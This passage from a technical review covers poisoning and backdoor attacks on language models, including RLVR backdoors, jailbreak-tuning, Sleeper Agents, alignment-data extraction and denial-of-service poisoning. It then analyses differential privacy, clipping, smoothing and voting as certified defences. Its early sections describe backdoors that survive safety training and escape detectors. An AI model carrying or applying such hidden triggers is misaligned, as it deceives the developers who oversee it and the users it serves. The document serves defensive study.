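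Few annotators could write 5% of a company's feedback, but later attacks have needed a smaller share. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker replaces human feedback. The checker might test whether a mathematics answer is correct, but it does not judge whether the rest of the reply is safe. About 200 poisoned prompts, or 2% of the training set, were enough to plant a backdoor in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave harmful replies to between 60% and 76% of harmful requests, compared with between 9% and 25% for the original models. The poisoned models scored about the same in mathematics, science and programming as models trained on clean data.

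A jailbreak prompt can also become the trigger for a backdoor. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4 on data that included harmful examples containing a jailbreak prompt. The model became much more harmful when that prompt was present, but hardly changed when users asked in the normal way. This was also more effective than fine-tuning the model on harmful examples without the jailbreak and using the jailbreak only afterwards.

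Such backdoors are difficult to remove, and success in removing one type is weak evidence of success with another. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) compares a new backdoor with two older ones. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the new one succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 26.9% for a backdoor planted through human feedback. After researchers applied various defences, the new one still succeeded between 76.4% and 91.4% of the time.

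The other comparison was with Sleeper Agents, a well-known backdoor from 2024 that had survived safety training. On a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, two of four defences reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agents from 93.2% to zero, but the new backdoor's rate stayed above 88% under all four. A detector caught 98% of the test prompts for Sleeper Agents but none for the new backdoor. Testing only on the older backdoor would therefore have given a developer false confidence in these defences.

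The evidence is much weaker for attackers who can reach only the pre-training data, such as text on public websites. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the data to plant a jailbreak backdoor. After later safety training, the trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making their replies incoherent, but it did not make them measurably less safe. The researchers used only about 5% of the data that developers had used for the original versions of these models, so a more capable model might learn the harmful behaviour properly.

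### When a company's safety data leaks

Confidential data can include a company's recipe for training its model as well as its customers' details. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover alignment data, the examples developers use to make a model safe, obedient or good at particular tasks. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish all its training data, so the researchers could check what they recovered.

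Chatbots use special formatting marks to separate the user's words from the model's. OLMo 2 saw these marks only in the later stages of training, so a prompt containing only the marks led it to generate examples like the ones from those stages, some nearly identical to real training examples. Researchers also recovered training questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning. This was surprising because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly teach a model to reproduce the questions.

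Barbero and colleagues compared texts by meaning and estimated that comparing them letter by letter would miss at least 90% of the leak. Part of that difference arises because they also define leakage more broadly, counting, for example, a mathematics problem with the same wording but different answer options. The broader definition makes sense if the concern is a competitor who wants useful training data. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on the extracted examples performed about as well on most tests as one trained on the originals, though it was worse at following precise instructions. The attack does not work directly on closed models, where the company controls the formatting marks.

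Leaked alignment data could also make a model easier to attack. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training lasts longer when its examples differ from the data used for later fine-tuning. They safety-trained Llama 2 models on the 1,000 or 5,000 examples most or least similar to the later data. They then fine-tuned the models on that data and measured a harmfulness score, the share of replies to harmful requests that were unsafe.

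Hsiung and colleagues highlight a difference of 10.33 percentage points. After fine-tuning on harmless chat conversations and their summaries, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 80.33% if its safety examples had been similar to this data and 70.00% if they had been dissimilar. Similar examples also led to higher scores in most other comparisons, usually by smaller margins. One gap reached 11.66 points, when the same model had only 1,000 safety examples and the later data was openly harmful. The result reversed in one case, when the 7-billion-parameter model was trained with 5,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned on openly harmful data. It scored 67.00% with similar examples and 69.67% with dissimilar ones.

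The 10-point gap probably overstates the effect on durability, because the 13-billion-parameter models with similar safety examples already averaged 16.67% before any fine-tuning, compared with 10.33% for those with dissimilar ones. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. With all 7,700 or so examples, the score after fine-tuning on the same conversations was 53.33%.

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that companies should keep their alignment data private, because an attacker who knew it could design fine-tuning data to resemble it, though they did not test such an attacker. Barbero and colleagues showed how someone might obtain the data from an open model, but neither group carried out the whole attack. The attack mainly threatens companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The energy supplier chooses its own fine-tuning data, but any accidental loss of safety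 could be greater if its emails resembled the original safety examples.

### Making a model unusable

A denial-of-service attack makes a system too slow, too expensive or too unreliable to use. Language models produce text one token at a time, so a longer reply costs more and keeps other users waiting. Asking for an extremely long reply has a limited effect. When Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this on seven models in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, the replies averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. They attribute the limit to fine-tuning, because a model rarely writes more than the longest answer in its fine-tuning data.

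One poisoned example was enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini write until they reached their maximum of 16,384 tokens when asked for repetition. After clean fine-tuning, they had written about 500. Researchers fine-tuned the models through OpenAI's commercial service on ten examples, one of which had an extremely long, repetitive answer. This cost less than a dollar and did not change the quality of the models' ordinary answers.

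The effect was narrow, however. Poisoning with a repetitive answer did not lengthen replies to other kinds of request, and poisoned examples based on long articles or code did not work. The energy supplier could also limit the damage by setting a low maximum length for replies, since few questions about a bill need thousands of words. Agents are harder to protect with a length limit. Gao and colleagues also built backdoors that made agents repeat the same action or enter an endless loop, though here the attacker controlled the training process as well as the data.

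Zhang and colleagues achieved denial of service by poisoning pre-training data. Their trigger made models produce gibberish, in some cases for every prompt that contained it. This behaviour survived safety training even when only 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned. Their jailbreak backdoor failed, which suggests that disrupting a model's output is easier than making it do something complicated.

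The same researchers describe how the attack might be used against retrieval systems, in which a model looks up documents and bases its answer on them. A website owner could put the trigger on a page so that any poisoned model that retrieved the page would fail to answer. Publishers could use this to stop chatbots from using their work, but anyone who can add a document to a company's knowledge base could also use it to block answers on a subject. They placed the trigger directly in users' prompts, so they did not test whether the attack would work through a retrieved page.

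Attackers can also use safety filters to cause denial of service. Many companies use a separate model to check requests and block dangerous ones. A jailbreak makes a dangerous request look acceptable, and *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that do the opposite, by making the filter reject legitimate requests. The attacker can either use specially written text or poison the filter's fine-tuning data.

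*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a denial-of-service attack that makes a safety filter block most of a user's requests. The attacker inserts a short, harmless-looking text into a template that the user's software adds to each request, and the user does not notice it. The attacker needs access to the template, and anyone who inspected the user's configuration files would find the inserted text. The attack only works on systems with a filter, so adding one to stop jailbreaks can expose a system to denial of service.

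### Which links have good evidence

The links depend on more than one weakness. Stronger refusals might have stopped Claude from reciting a novel, but they would leave the text in its weights and would not stop a model from writing endlessly. Stricter filtering could also make it easier for an attacker to get legitimate requests blocked. In the table, "well shown" means at least two studies measured the effect in language models.

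| Direction | What happens | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning to privacy | Tampered data or weights make a model leak more training data | Tramèr and colleagues; Panda and colleagues; Rashid and colleagues | Well shown, in models of up to 7 billion parameters |
| Evasion to privacy, training data | Hostile prompts draw out memorised text | Ko and colleagues; Ahmed and colleagues | Well shown for public text; weak for private records that appear once |
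| Evasion to privacy, data in the prompt | Jailbreaks reveal details that the model is reading | *PIG* | One study, on six models |
| Poisoning to evasion, late training | A trigger works as a stored jailbreak | Rando and Tramèr; *Backdoors in RLVR*; *Jailbreak-Tuning*; *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* | Well shown |
| Poisoning to evasion, pre-training | The same, through public text | Zhang and colleagues | One study, which found no lasting effect on safety |
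| Confidentiality to evasion | Known alignment data helps an attacker undo safety training | Hsiung and colleagues | One study of similarity; the attack itself is untested |
| Poisoning to availability | A model writes endlessly or produces gibberish | Gao and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Well shown |
| Retrieved documents to availability | A page containing a trigger blocks answers | Zhang and colleagues | Proposed, but untested through retrieval |
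| Evasion or poisoning to availability, through a filter | A safety filter rejects legitimate requests | *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* | One study |

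## The view that limiting each record's influence covers privacy and poisoning

A model can leak an email, or be corrupted by a poisoned one, only if training on that email changed the model. Some researchers therefore expect that limiting each record's influence during training will reduce both risks.

Differential privacy is the obvious candidate because it limits the influence of every record, whatever its content, so the energy supplier would not need to know which emails are private, which are poisoned or what the attacker wants. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, attribute DP-SGD's protection against membership inference and data reconstruction to this limit. The limit also directly opposes the attack in *Truth Serum*, which works by making one person's record as influential as possible.

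### The formal guarantee

Let M be a training method with some built-in randomness, so that training twice on the same data can produce different models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be the set of all models with a given property, such as reproducing a certain customer's phone number or responding to a trigger with a fraudulent link. As *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains, e^ε limits how far one record can multiply the probability of an outcome. δ limits how much the record can add on top, which leaves room for a rare but catastrophic leak. Researchers call the guarantee "pure" when δ is zero. With pure DP and ε = 0.1, one record can raise a probability by at most about a tenth of its value.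 With ε = 2 it can multiply the probability by up to 7.4, and with ε = 8 by up to almost 3,000.

Both protections depend on what the company counts as one record. If each email is a record, a customer who wrote 20 emails has weaker privacy protection than one who wrote one, and an attacker who sends 20 emails has the influence of 20 records. Treating all of a customer's emails as one record solves both problems unless the attacker opens many accounts. However, it usually requires more noise for the same privacy budget.

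### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary training, the training program repeatedly takes a small random batch of records and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient measures how the model's error on that record would change if each weight changed slightly. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the average error.

DP-SGD changes this step in two ways. First, it clips the gradients: any gradient longer than a fixed limit C is shortened to length C, while its direction stays the same. Then it adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total. If w stands for the weights, b for the number of records in the batch, η for the size of the step and gᵢ for the gradient of record i, the update is:

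new w = w − (η/b) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC for each weight, where σ is the noise multiplier.

For example, consider a model with only two weights and a clipping threshold C of 1. An ordinary email has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so clipping does not change it. A poisoned email has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). Clipping therefore reduces the poisoned email's influence on the weights from ten times that of the ordinary email to twice.

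Clipping ensures that no record changes the total by more than C, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size. Each training step leaks a little more information, so the developer adds up the leakage over all the steps to get ε for a chosen δ. The guarantee needs clipping because one extreme record could otherwise outweigh any fixed amount of noise. It also needs noise, since even a small contribution could leave an exact trace in the weights without it.

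### From one poisoned record to many

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, but most attackers plant more. A short argument extends it to any number. Let p₀ be the probability that training on clean data produces the outcome that the attacker wants, and let pⱼ be the same probability after the attacker has inserted j records. Each dataset in this sequence differs from the next by one record. Under pure DP, p₁ is therefore at most e^ε · p₀, p₂ is at most e^ε · p₁, and so on up to k records:

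p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀

Researchers call this extension group privacy. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used it to propose differential privacy as a general defence against poisoning. Their attacker knows the entire training set and the training method, and lacks only the random numbers drawn during training. The bound holds for every attack this attacker could devise, including ones not yet invented.

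Suppose the attacker wants the chatbot to respond to a trigger with a particular fraudulent link, and the chance of this after clean training is one in a million. The bound then gives these maximum probabilities:

| Poisoned records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| 6 | 1.8 in a million | 0.16 |
| 7 | 2.0 in a million | No limit |
| 100 | 0.022 | No limit |
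| 138 | 0.98 | No limit |
| 139 | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives a number above one, which rules nothing out. This happens with more than 138 poisoned records at ε = 0.1, more than six at ε = 2, and more than one at ε = 8.

An attack may fail even when the bound is uninformative, because the bound covers the worst possible attack on any training method with the same guarantee, and a particular method may resist much better. For example, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) found in *AMULET* that DP-SGD with ε = 1 suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 records in a language model that classified text by sentiment, although the bound's factor of e^67 was far too large to be informative.

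DP-SGD adds normally distributed noise, which cannot give a pure guarantee, so δ has to be included. Each inserted record adds another δ, and the later steps multiply the earlier additions. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, give the resulting formula:

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

If δ is also one in a million, the bound for ε = 0.1 becomes uninformative after 114 records instead of 138. For ε = 2 and six records, the maximum probability rises from 0.16 to 0.19.

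The company could not measure p₀ directly, because checking a one-in-a-million chance would take millions of training runs. Assuming a tiny value is reasonable when the attacker wants something specific and arbitrary, such as one link after one trigger. The assumption fails if the attacker only wants a less accurate chatbot, since clean training can easily produce a slightly worse one. Such attacks also tend to use a lot of poison, and Oprea and Jagielski describe the bound as very weak against them.

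Some methods give tighter bounds for DP-SGD than the generic formula does. A training run that satisfies the guarantee for one pair of ε and δ also satisfies it with a larger ε and a smaller δ, so each pair is one point on a curve. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole curve to obtain stronger certificates for image classifiers. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) and *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) derive tighter limits for groups of records from the way DP-SGD samples batches and adds noise. A better calculation could therefore change the cut-off of 114, but protection would still weaken as the attacker added records.

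### Why privacy survives poisoning

The limit on poisoning weakens with every record the attacker plants, but the privacy guarantee for a customer does not. The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs that contain poisoned records. Let D contain the attacker's emails and other customers' emails, and let D′ contain the same emails plus one from a customer, Anna. The poisoned emails are in both datasets, so only Anna's email distinguishes them, and it can still multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε (plus δ). The guarantee therefore holds even for a poisoned dataset, as Tramèr and colleagues note.

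Differential privacy has an advantage over most defences against poisoning because its guarantee doesn't assume that the data is well behaved. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* points out that robust statistical methods, which tolerate some corrupted data, have guarantees that depend on the rest of the data being well behaved.

Under pure DP, the share of members that a membership inference attack identifies can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags. With ε = 2 and one false alarm per thousand non-members, the attack could identify at most 0.74% of members, however much poison the attacker added. With ε = 5, the limit would be about 15%. By comparison, attacks with poisoning identified 59% of members in the image experiments in *Truth Serum*.

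Email replies often quote earlier messages, so a private detail may occur in several records, and its protection then weakens in the same way as the poisoning bound. The privacy guarantee for the company's emails holds even if the publisher of the downloaded model has tampered with its weights. The poisoning bound, however, does not protect against a backdoor already in those weights, because p₀, the probability of the bad outcome without any poisoned emails, may then be close to one.

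The same mathematics can also be used to test a privacy claim. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) designed poisoning attacks to measure how private DP-SGD is in practice. If four poisoned records raise the probability of some outcome from 1% to 50%, a pure differential privacy guarantee with ε below about 0.98 must be false, because it would not allow four records to have so large an effect.

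### When a private method is automatically robust

Statisticians knew of the link between privacy and robustness before anyone applied it to poisoned neural networks. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) calls it a folklore fact and traces it to Dwork and Lei's 2009 work. As a rule of thumb, changing about 1/ε records does not change a private method's results much. That is about ten records for ε = 0.1, but less than one for ε = 2.

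Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, prove the strongest version of the claim. Suppose a private method fails to give an accurate result on clean data with only a small probability β. They apply the argument above, with failure as the bad outcome, to show that the method stays accurate when an attacker corrupts up to roughly ln(1/β)/ε records. If β is small enough, this can be a fixed percentage of the dataset. For several standard problems, such as estimating an average, the best private methods fail this rarely, so they are robust without any extra design.

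The required failure rate is extremely low. Suppose the energy supplier has 100,000 emails and wants to tolerate 1,000 poisoned ones with ε = 0.1. The probability that training on clean data fails would have to be below e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. δ would also have to be extremely small, whereas Georgiev and Hopkins note that researchers normally choose much larger values. The company could not reach this failure rate by training many times and keeping the best model, because every run leaks more private information. It also could not verify the rate by testing. A chatbot can also fail in far more ways than an estimate of an average.

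*Robust and Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2021) warns that because differential privacy limits the effect of a single outlier, one "might be misled into thinking that privacy ensures robustness". The paper presents new methods for estimating an average that remain accurate and private when an attacker corrupts a fraction of the data. Even for this simple task, the methods do not rely on the privacy guarantee alone to handle large amounts of poisoned data.

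### How far attacks on private models get

Ma and colleagues tested their proposal by attacking differentially private models. They measured an attacker's progress with a score that falls as the trained model gets closer to what the attacker wants. Under pure DP (δ = 0), an attacker who changes k records cannot reduce the expected score below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. Reducing it tenfold therefore takes at least 24 changed records when ε = 0.1 and at least two when ε = 2. The expected score also cannot reach zero if it started above zero, but the theory does not rule this out when δ is above zero.

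Their experiments used logistic and ridge regression, which are much simpler than language models. One dataset described 310 orthopaedic patients, and the attacker tried to make a model trained with ε = 0.1 classify ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. The attack succeeded against two ways of adding noise. In another test, with ε = 1, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records substantially raised the predicted quality of a poor wine. The attacks worked better when the attacker could change more records or the privacy budget was larger.

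None of the attacks did as much damage as the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be too pessimistic, because it ignores how a particular model learns, or that their attacks may not have been strong enough. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. With ε = 0.1 and 100 changed records, the bound allows the attacker to reduce the quantity they are trying to minimise by a factor of 22,000, so falling short of it is weak evidence that the model has more protection than the bound guarantees.

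### What clipping does and what noise does

Clipping and noise, the two parts of DP-SGD, oppose poisoning in different ways, although the theory treats them as a single method. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) started from the gradients instead of the privacy guarantee. They found that in small image classifiers, poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients tend to point in a different direction. They proposed "gradient shaping", which covers any defence that reduces these differences, and used DP-SGD as an existing example. They varied the clipping limit and the noise separately, often with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

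Clipping worked well against a single poisoned record. In a logistic regression model trained on shopping records, one poisoned record caused the intended mistake in 46.6% of attempts. Strict clipping without noise reduced this to 9.3%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, clipping cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy. Looser clipping combined with noise can sometimes give similar protection with less loss of accuracy. In the image classifier, this combination protected almost as well as strict clipping, with a 15% loss of accuracy.

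Attackers with several poisoned records could defeat clipping. On the shopping data, clipping alone never reduced their success rate below 94.7%, though at the strictest setting they needed 5.4 poisoned records on average instead of 1.1. Clipping limits each gradient separately, so five clipped gradients that point the same way can still change the model five times as much as one. Adding noise reduced the success rate to 7.1% and raised the average number of poisoned records needed to 27.5, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy.

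Hong and colleagues explain that an attacker can also overcome noise, because random noise tends to cancel out while the poisoned gradients keep pointing in the same direction. This takes many more records than overcoming clipping. The researchers suggest that noise lowers accuracy so much because DP-SGD keeps adding the same amount even as the gradients shrink during training. The noise therefore increasingly obscures the signal from the clean data. Reducing the noise as the gradients shrink might preserve accuracy, but their proposed way of doing this would give up the privacy guarantee.

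Results were mixed for indiscriminate poisoning. When the attacker added mislabelled examples equal to 40% of the clean data, clipping reduced the drop in accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise did not help further. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack, and one setting increased the drop from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack used 4,320 poisoned images, of which 3,970 were identical. Hong and colleagues consider it unrealistic, and a company that removed duplicates would probably catch it. But it illustrates why limiting each record's influence is a poor defence against a large group of records that all change the model in the same way.

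One of their experiments resembles the energy supplier's situation more closely, because the defender started with an ordinary model and used DP-SGD only for later training. The attack success rate fell from 46.6% to 17.8% with one poisoned record, and from 100% to 61.6% with several. Training the original model with DP-SGD and then updating it without DP-SGD gave similar protection against one poisoned record, but every attack with several records still succeeded.

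### Does the guarantee itself help?

Oprea and Jagielski object that the poisoning bound makes the wrong comparison for someone choosing a defence. It compares a private model trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data. The company needs to know whether a private model would do better than an ordinary one when both are trained on the same poisoned emails.

They tested this with logistic regression models that distinguish handwritten threes from fives. The attacker planted five copies of a test image with the wrong label. To isolate the effect of differential privacy, the researchers used objective perturbation, which adds noise to the quantity that training minimises and does not clip gradients. A score of zero meant complete recovery from the attack, and one meant no improvement over an undefended model. The median score was 9.2 with ε = 2 and 27.3 with ε = 0.5, so the private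 models did much worse than the undefended one, especially when privacy was stricter.

These scores are consistent with the bound. They compare the private model's error on the target image with that of an ordinary model trained on clean data, so they include any error that the noise would have caused without an attack. A private model could score above one even if the poison had no effect on it. Oprea and Jagielski also found that the images easiest to poison were usually the ones that private models misclassified anyway. A customer may not care whether noise or an attacker caused a wrong answer, but the scores are better evidence that noise reduces accuracy than that it makes poisoning more powerful.

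Clipping without noise did better. At the best setting, the median score was 0.24, the clipped model resisted the attack better than an ordinary model in 60% of cases, and accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.7%. Clipping too tightly reduced accuracy to 88% and raised the median score to 5.7. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that DP-SGD's success against poisoning probably comes from clipping, not from differential privacy itself.

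That fits the results of Hong and colleagues for a single poisoned record. With several, however, clipping alone failed and noise reduced the attack's success. Oprea and Jagielski also acknowledge that noise gave more protection than clipping alone in an earlier study of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model. Their own test of noise used a different training method on a very simple model, so it cannot show that noise is useless in DP-SGD. It seems more likely that clipping provides most of the protection against a few poisoned records, while noise makes the attacker use more of them but often greatly reduces the model's accuracy.

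A company that cares only about poisoning could therefore try clipping without noise, which is less demanding but provides no proof of privacy or robustness. A company that already needs differential privacy gets clipping as part of DP-SGD, so any resistance to poisoning requires nothing extra. Neither choice covers messages that the finished chatbot reads, so some researchers add noise to the model's inputs instead.

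## The view that noise and voting can extend the guarantee to evasion

The definition of differential privacy applies to any calculation on a list of records, not only a training set. An image, for example, is a list of pixels. If a model adds enough noise to limit each pixel's influence on its answer, an attacker who changes only a few pixels can have little effect on that answer.

Training and answering then become one random procedure, which takes a training set and an input and produces an answer. If small changes to the training set or the input barely change the probability of each answer, an answer that is clearly the most probable will remain so under poisoning, evasion or both at once.

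### Treating pixels as records

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, first made this connection. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise to an image or to an early stage of the model's calculations. It runs the model many times with fresh noise and averages the score of each category. If the noisy scores satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for changes up to a chosen size, the usual limits, e^ε and δ, apply to each average score. An attacker might lower the leading score and raise the second one at the same time, so ε counts twice. The leading category is certain to stay ahead if:

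leading score > e^(2ε) · second score + (1 + e^ε) · δ

If ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, and the two highest average scores are 0.6 and 0.2, an attacker can lower the first to no less than 0.36 and raise the second to no more than 0.33, so the answer cannot change. If the second score started at 0.25, it could reach 0.41, and the method would give no certificate.

Lecuyer and colleagues measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which ran from 0 to 1. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, their models classified about 60% of test images correctly with a certificate for changes of up to 0.1. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by about nine percentage points. A change of 0.1 is very small. An attacker held to that limit can alter a single pixel value by a tenth of its range, or many values by much less.

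Researchers now call this approach randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest possible guarantee of this kind for normally distributed noise. It certified 49% of ImageNet predictions as correct against changes to the image of up to 0.5 in ℓ2 distance.

These defences do not protect the training data, because adding noise to a test image does not remove a customer's details from the model's weights. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that their use of differential privacy is separate from private training. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) was an early attempt to provide both private training and certified robustness to evasion in one model.

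### One certificate for the training data and the input

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input, so separate certificates for each do not cover it. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gives a joint certificate. For a particular training set and test image, it guarantees the same answer even if an attacker adds or removes up to R training records and changes the image by up to a distance ρ. It therefore covers a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern, but not one triggered by a large sticker.

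The "primal" and "dual" views in the title are equivalent descriptions of differential privacy. The primal view describes how well any statistical test could distinguish the results from two datasets. The dual view uses a privacy profile, a curve δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. The primal view is hard to apply when a system combines different kinds of noise, but a computer can combine privacy profiles numerically.

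To do this, the method compares the probability of each possible result with and without the attack. The logarithm of the ratio is the privacy loss. When two steps use independent noise, their losses add up. Training contributes thousands of DP-SGD steps and the noise on the image contributes one more, so the computer works out the distribution of the total loss and converts it into a single profile. Let p₁ be a lower limit on the probability of the leading answer before any attack, and p₂ an upper limit on the probability of the second. The answer is certified if:

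max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the lowest probability the attack could leave for the leading answer. The second is the lowest probability it could leave for all answers except the runner-up combined. If the two terms add up to more than one, the leading answer must still be ahead. The method checks every way of dividing R changes into additions and removals, which gives stronger certificates than treating all changes alike.

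When all the noise is normally distributed, the strength of the combined attack is √(a² + b²). Here a is the shift that the poisoned records cause, divided by the standard deviation of the training noise, and b is the shift in the altered image, divided by the standard deviation of the noise added to that image. If the leading answer has a probability of 99% and the second has 1%, the certificate holds up to a strength of about 2.33.

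The experiments used an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet, with a noise multiplier of 3 and batches of 128 images. For eight passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a rough calculation gives each poisoned image a strength of about 0.048. The certificate could then cover about 48 poisoned images if the attacker leaves the test image unchanged, or about 44 if the attacker also changes it by one standard deviation of the input noise. These figures assume that the model's confidence is 99%, so they are close to a best case.

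The paper plots its certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It tests no language model.

The certificate applies to the most common answer across many training runs, and any single model may answer differently. A developer therefore has to train many models to estimate p₁ and p₂, which uses more of the privacy budget if the answers are published. Like the poisoning bound, the certificate does not cover a backdoor already in the pre-trained weights.

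### Giving each record one vote

Developers can also limit a record's influence without adding noise. Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each record to a shard using only that record's content, so an attacker who inserts a record cannot move other records between shards. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged shard always produces the same model.

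Suppose there are 101 shards, and 70 models vote for the right answer, 20 for a wrong one and 11 for another. Each poisoned record enters only one shard, so at worst it switches one vote from the right answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead of 50 by two. After 24 poisoned records, the right answer still wins by 46 votes to 44. A 25th could produce a tie. The guarantee assumes that a single record fully controls its model's vote, so it holds however well the poison is designed.

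Altering a record counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different shard. The same vote therefore survives only 12 altered records.

More shards mean more votes for the attacker to overturn, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on image classifiers:

| Images | Shards | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions that half the test images survive |
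|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Thousands of poor models together still give the right answer on easy images, but on CIFAR-10, adding shards reduced accuracy so much that it also weakened the guarantee.

The assumption of complete control is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how each model could respond to falsified labels, and obtains stronger guarantees with far fewer shards. The result covers only changes to labels, and the exact calculation applies to very wide neural networks.

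### What a vote covers, and what noise adds

Voting also protects against backdoors, but only if the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). An ordinary evasion attack breaks this condition, because a change to the input that fools one model may fool most of the others.

Noise on the input can fill this gap. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gives an exact formula for combining the two defences, with N shards, R poisoned records and input noise whose privacy profile is δ_b:

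δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε)

With 100 shards and ten poisoned records, the attacker may control ten of the models. The other 90 keep whatever protection the input noise gives them.

A plain vote does not guarantee privacy. If the count is 51 to 50, one customer's email could decide the winner, and someone who knew all the other records could tell from the answer whether that email was included. Adding noise to the counts prevents this. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) traces the idea to a method called PATE, which trains models on separate shards and releases only the winner of a noisy vote.

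In the example with 101 shards, one record can lower one count by one and raise another by one. Adding Laplace noise (a standard choice for differential privacy) with a scale of 10 to each count gives ε = 0.2 for each answer. The right answer, with 70 votes, still wins about 98% of the time. But each answer uses more of the privacy budget, and simple addition gives ε = 20 for a hundred answers. PATE avoids this by using a limited number of noisy votes to train a separate model on public data. That model can then answer any number of questions.

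Noise also weakens the guarantee against poisoning. After 24 poisoned records, the plain vote is certain to end 46 to 44. With noise added to the counts, the right answer would win only slightly more often than the wrong one. A defender who wants both guarantees therefore needs a larger lead than either requires alone.

### Why text is harder than labels

A classifier gives one answer from a short list, whereas a language model chooses one token after another from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, so there are about 10^470 possible 100-token replies. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out that a certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged, so if poison changes one token, the certificates for all the tokens after it no longer hold.

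Many changes are also harmless. A reply about cleaning a kitchen could begin with "You" or "To" and give the same safe advice. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, where no token changes, from validity, where an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is usually easier to guarantee. In the vote of 70, 20 and 11, an attacker needs about 25 poisoned records to replace the winning token with another, but at least 35 to promote a token that has no votes, such as part of a fraudulent link.

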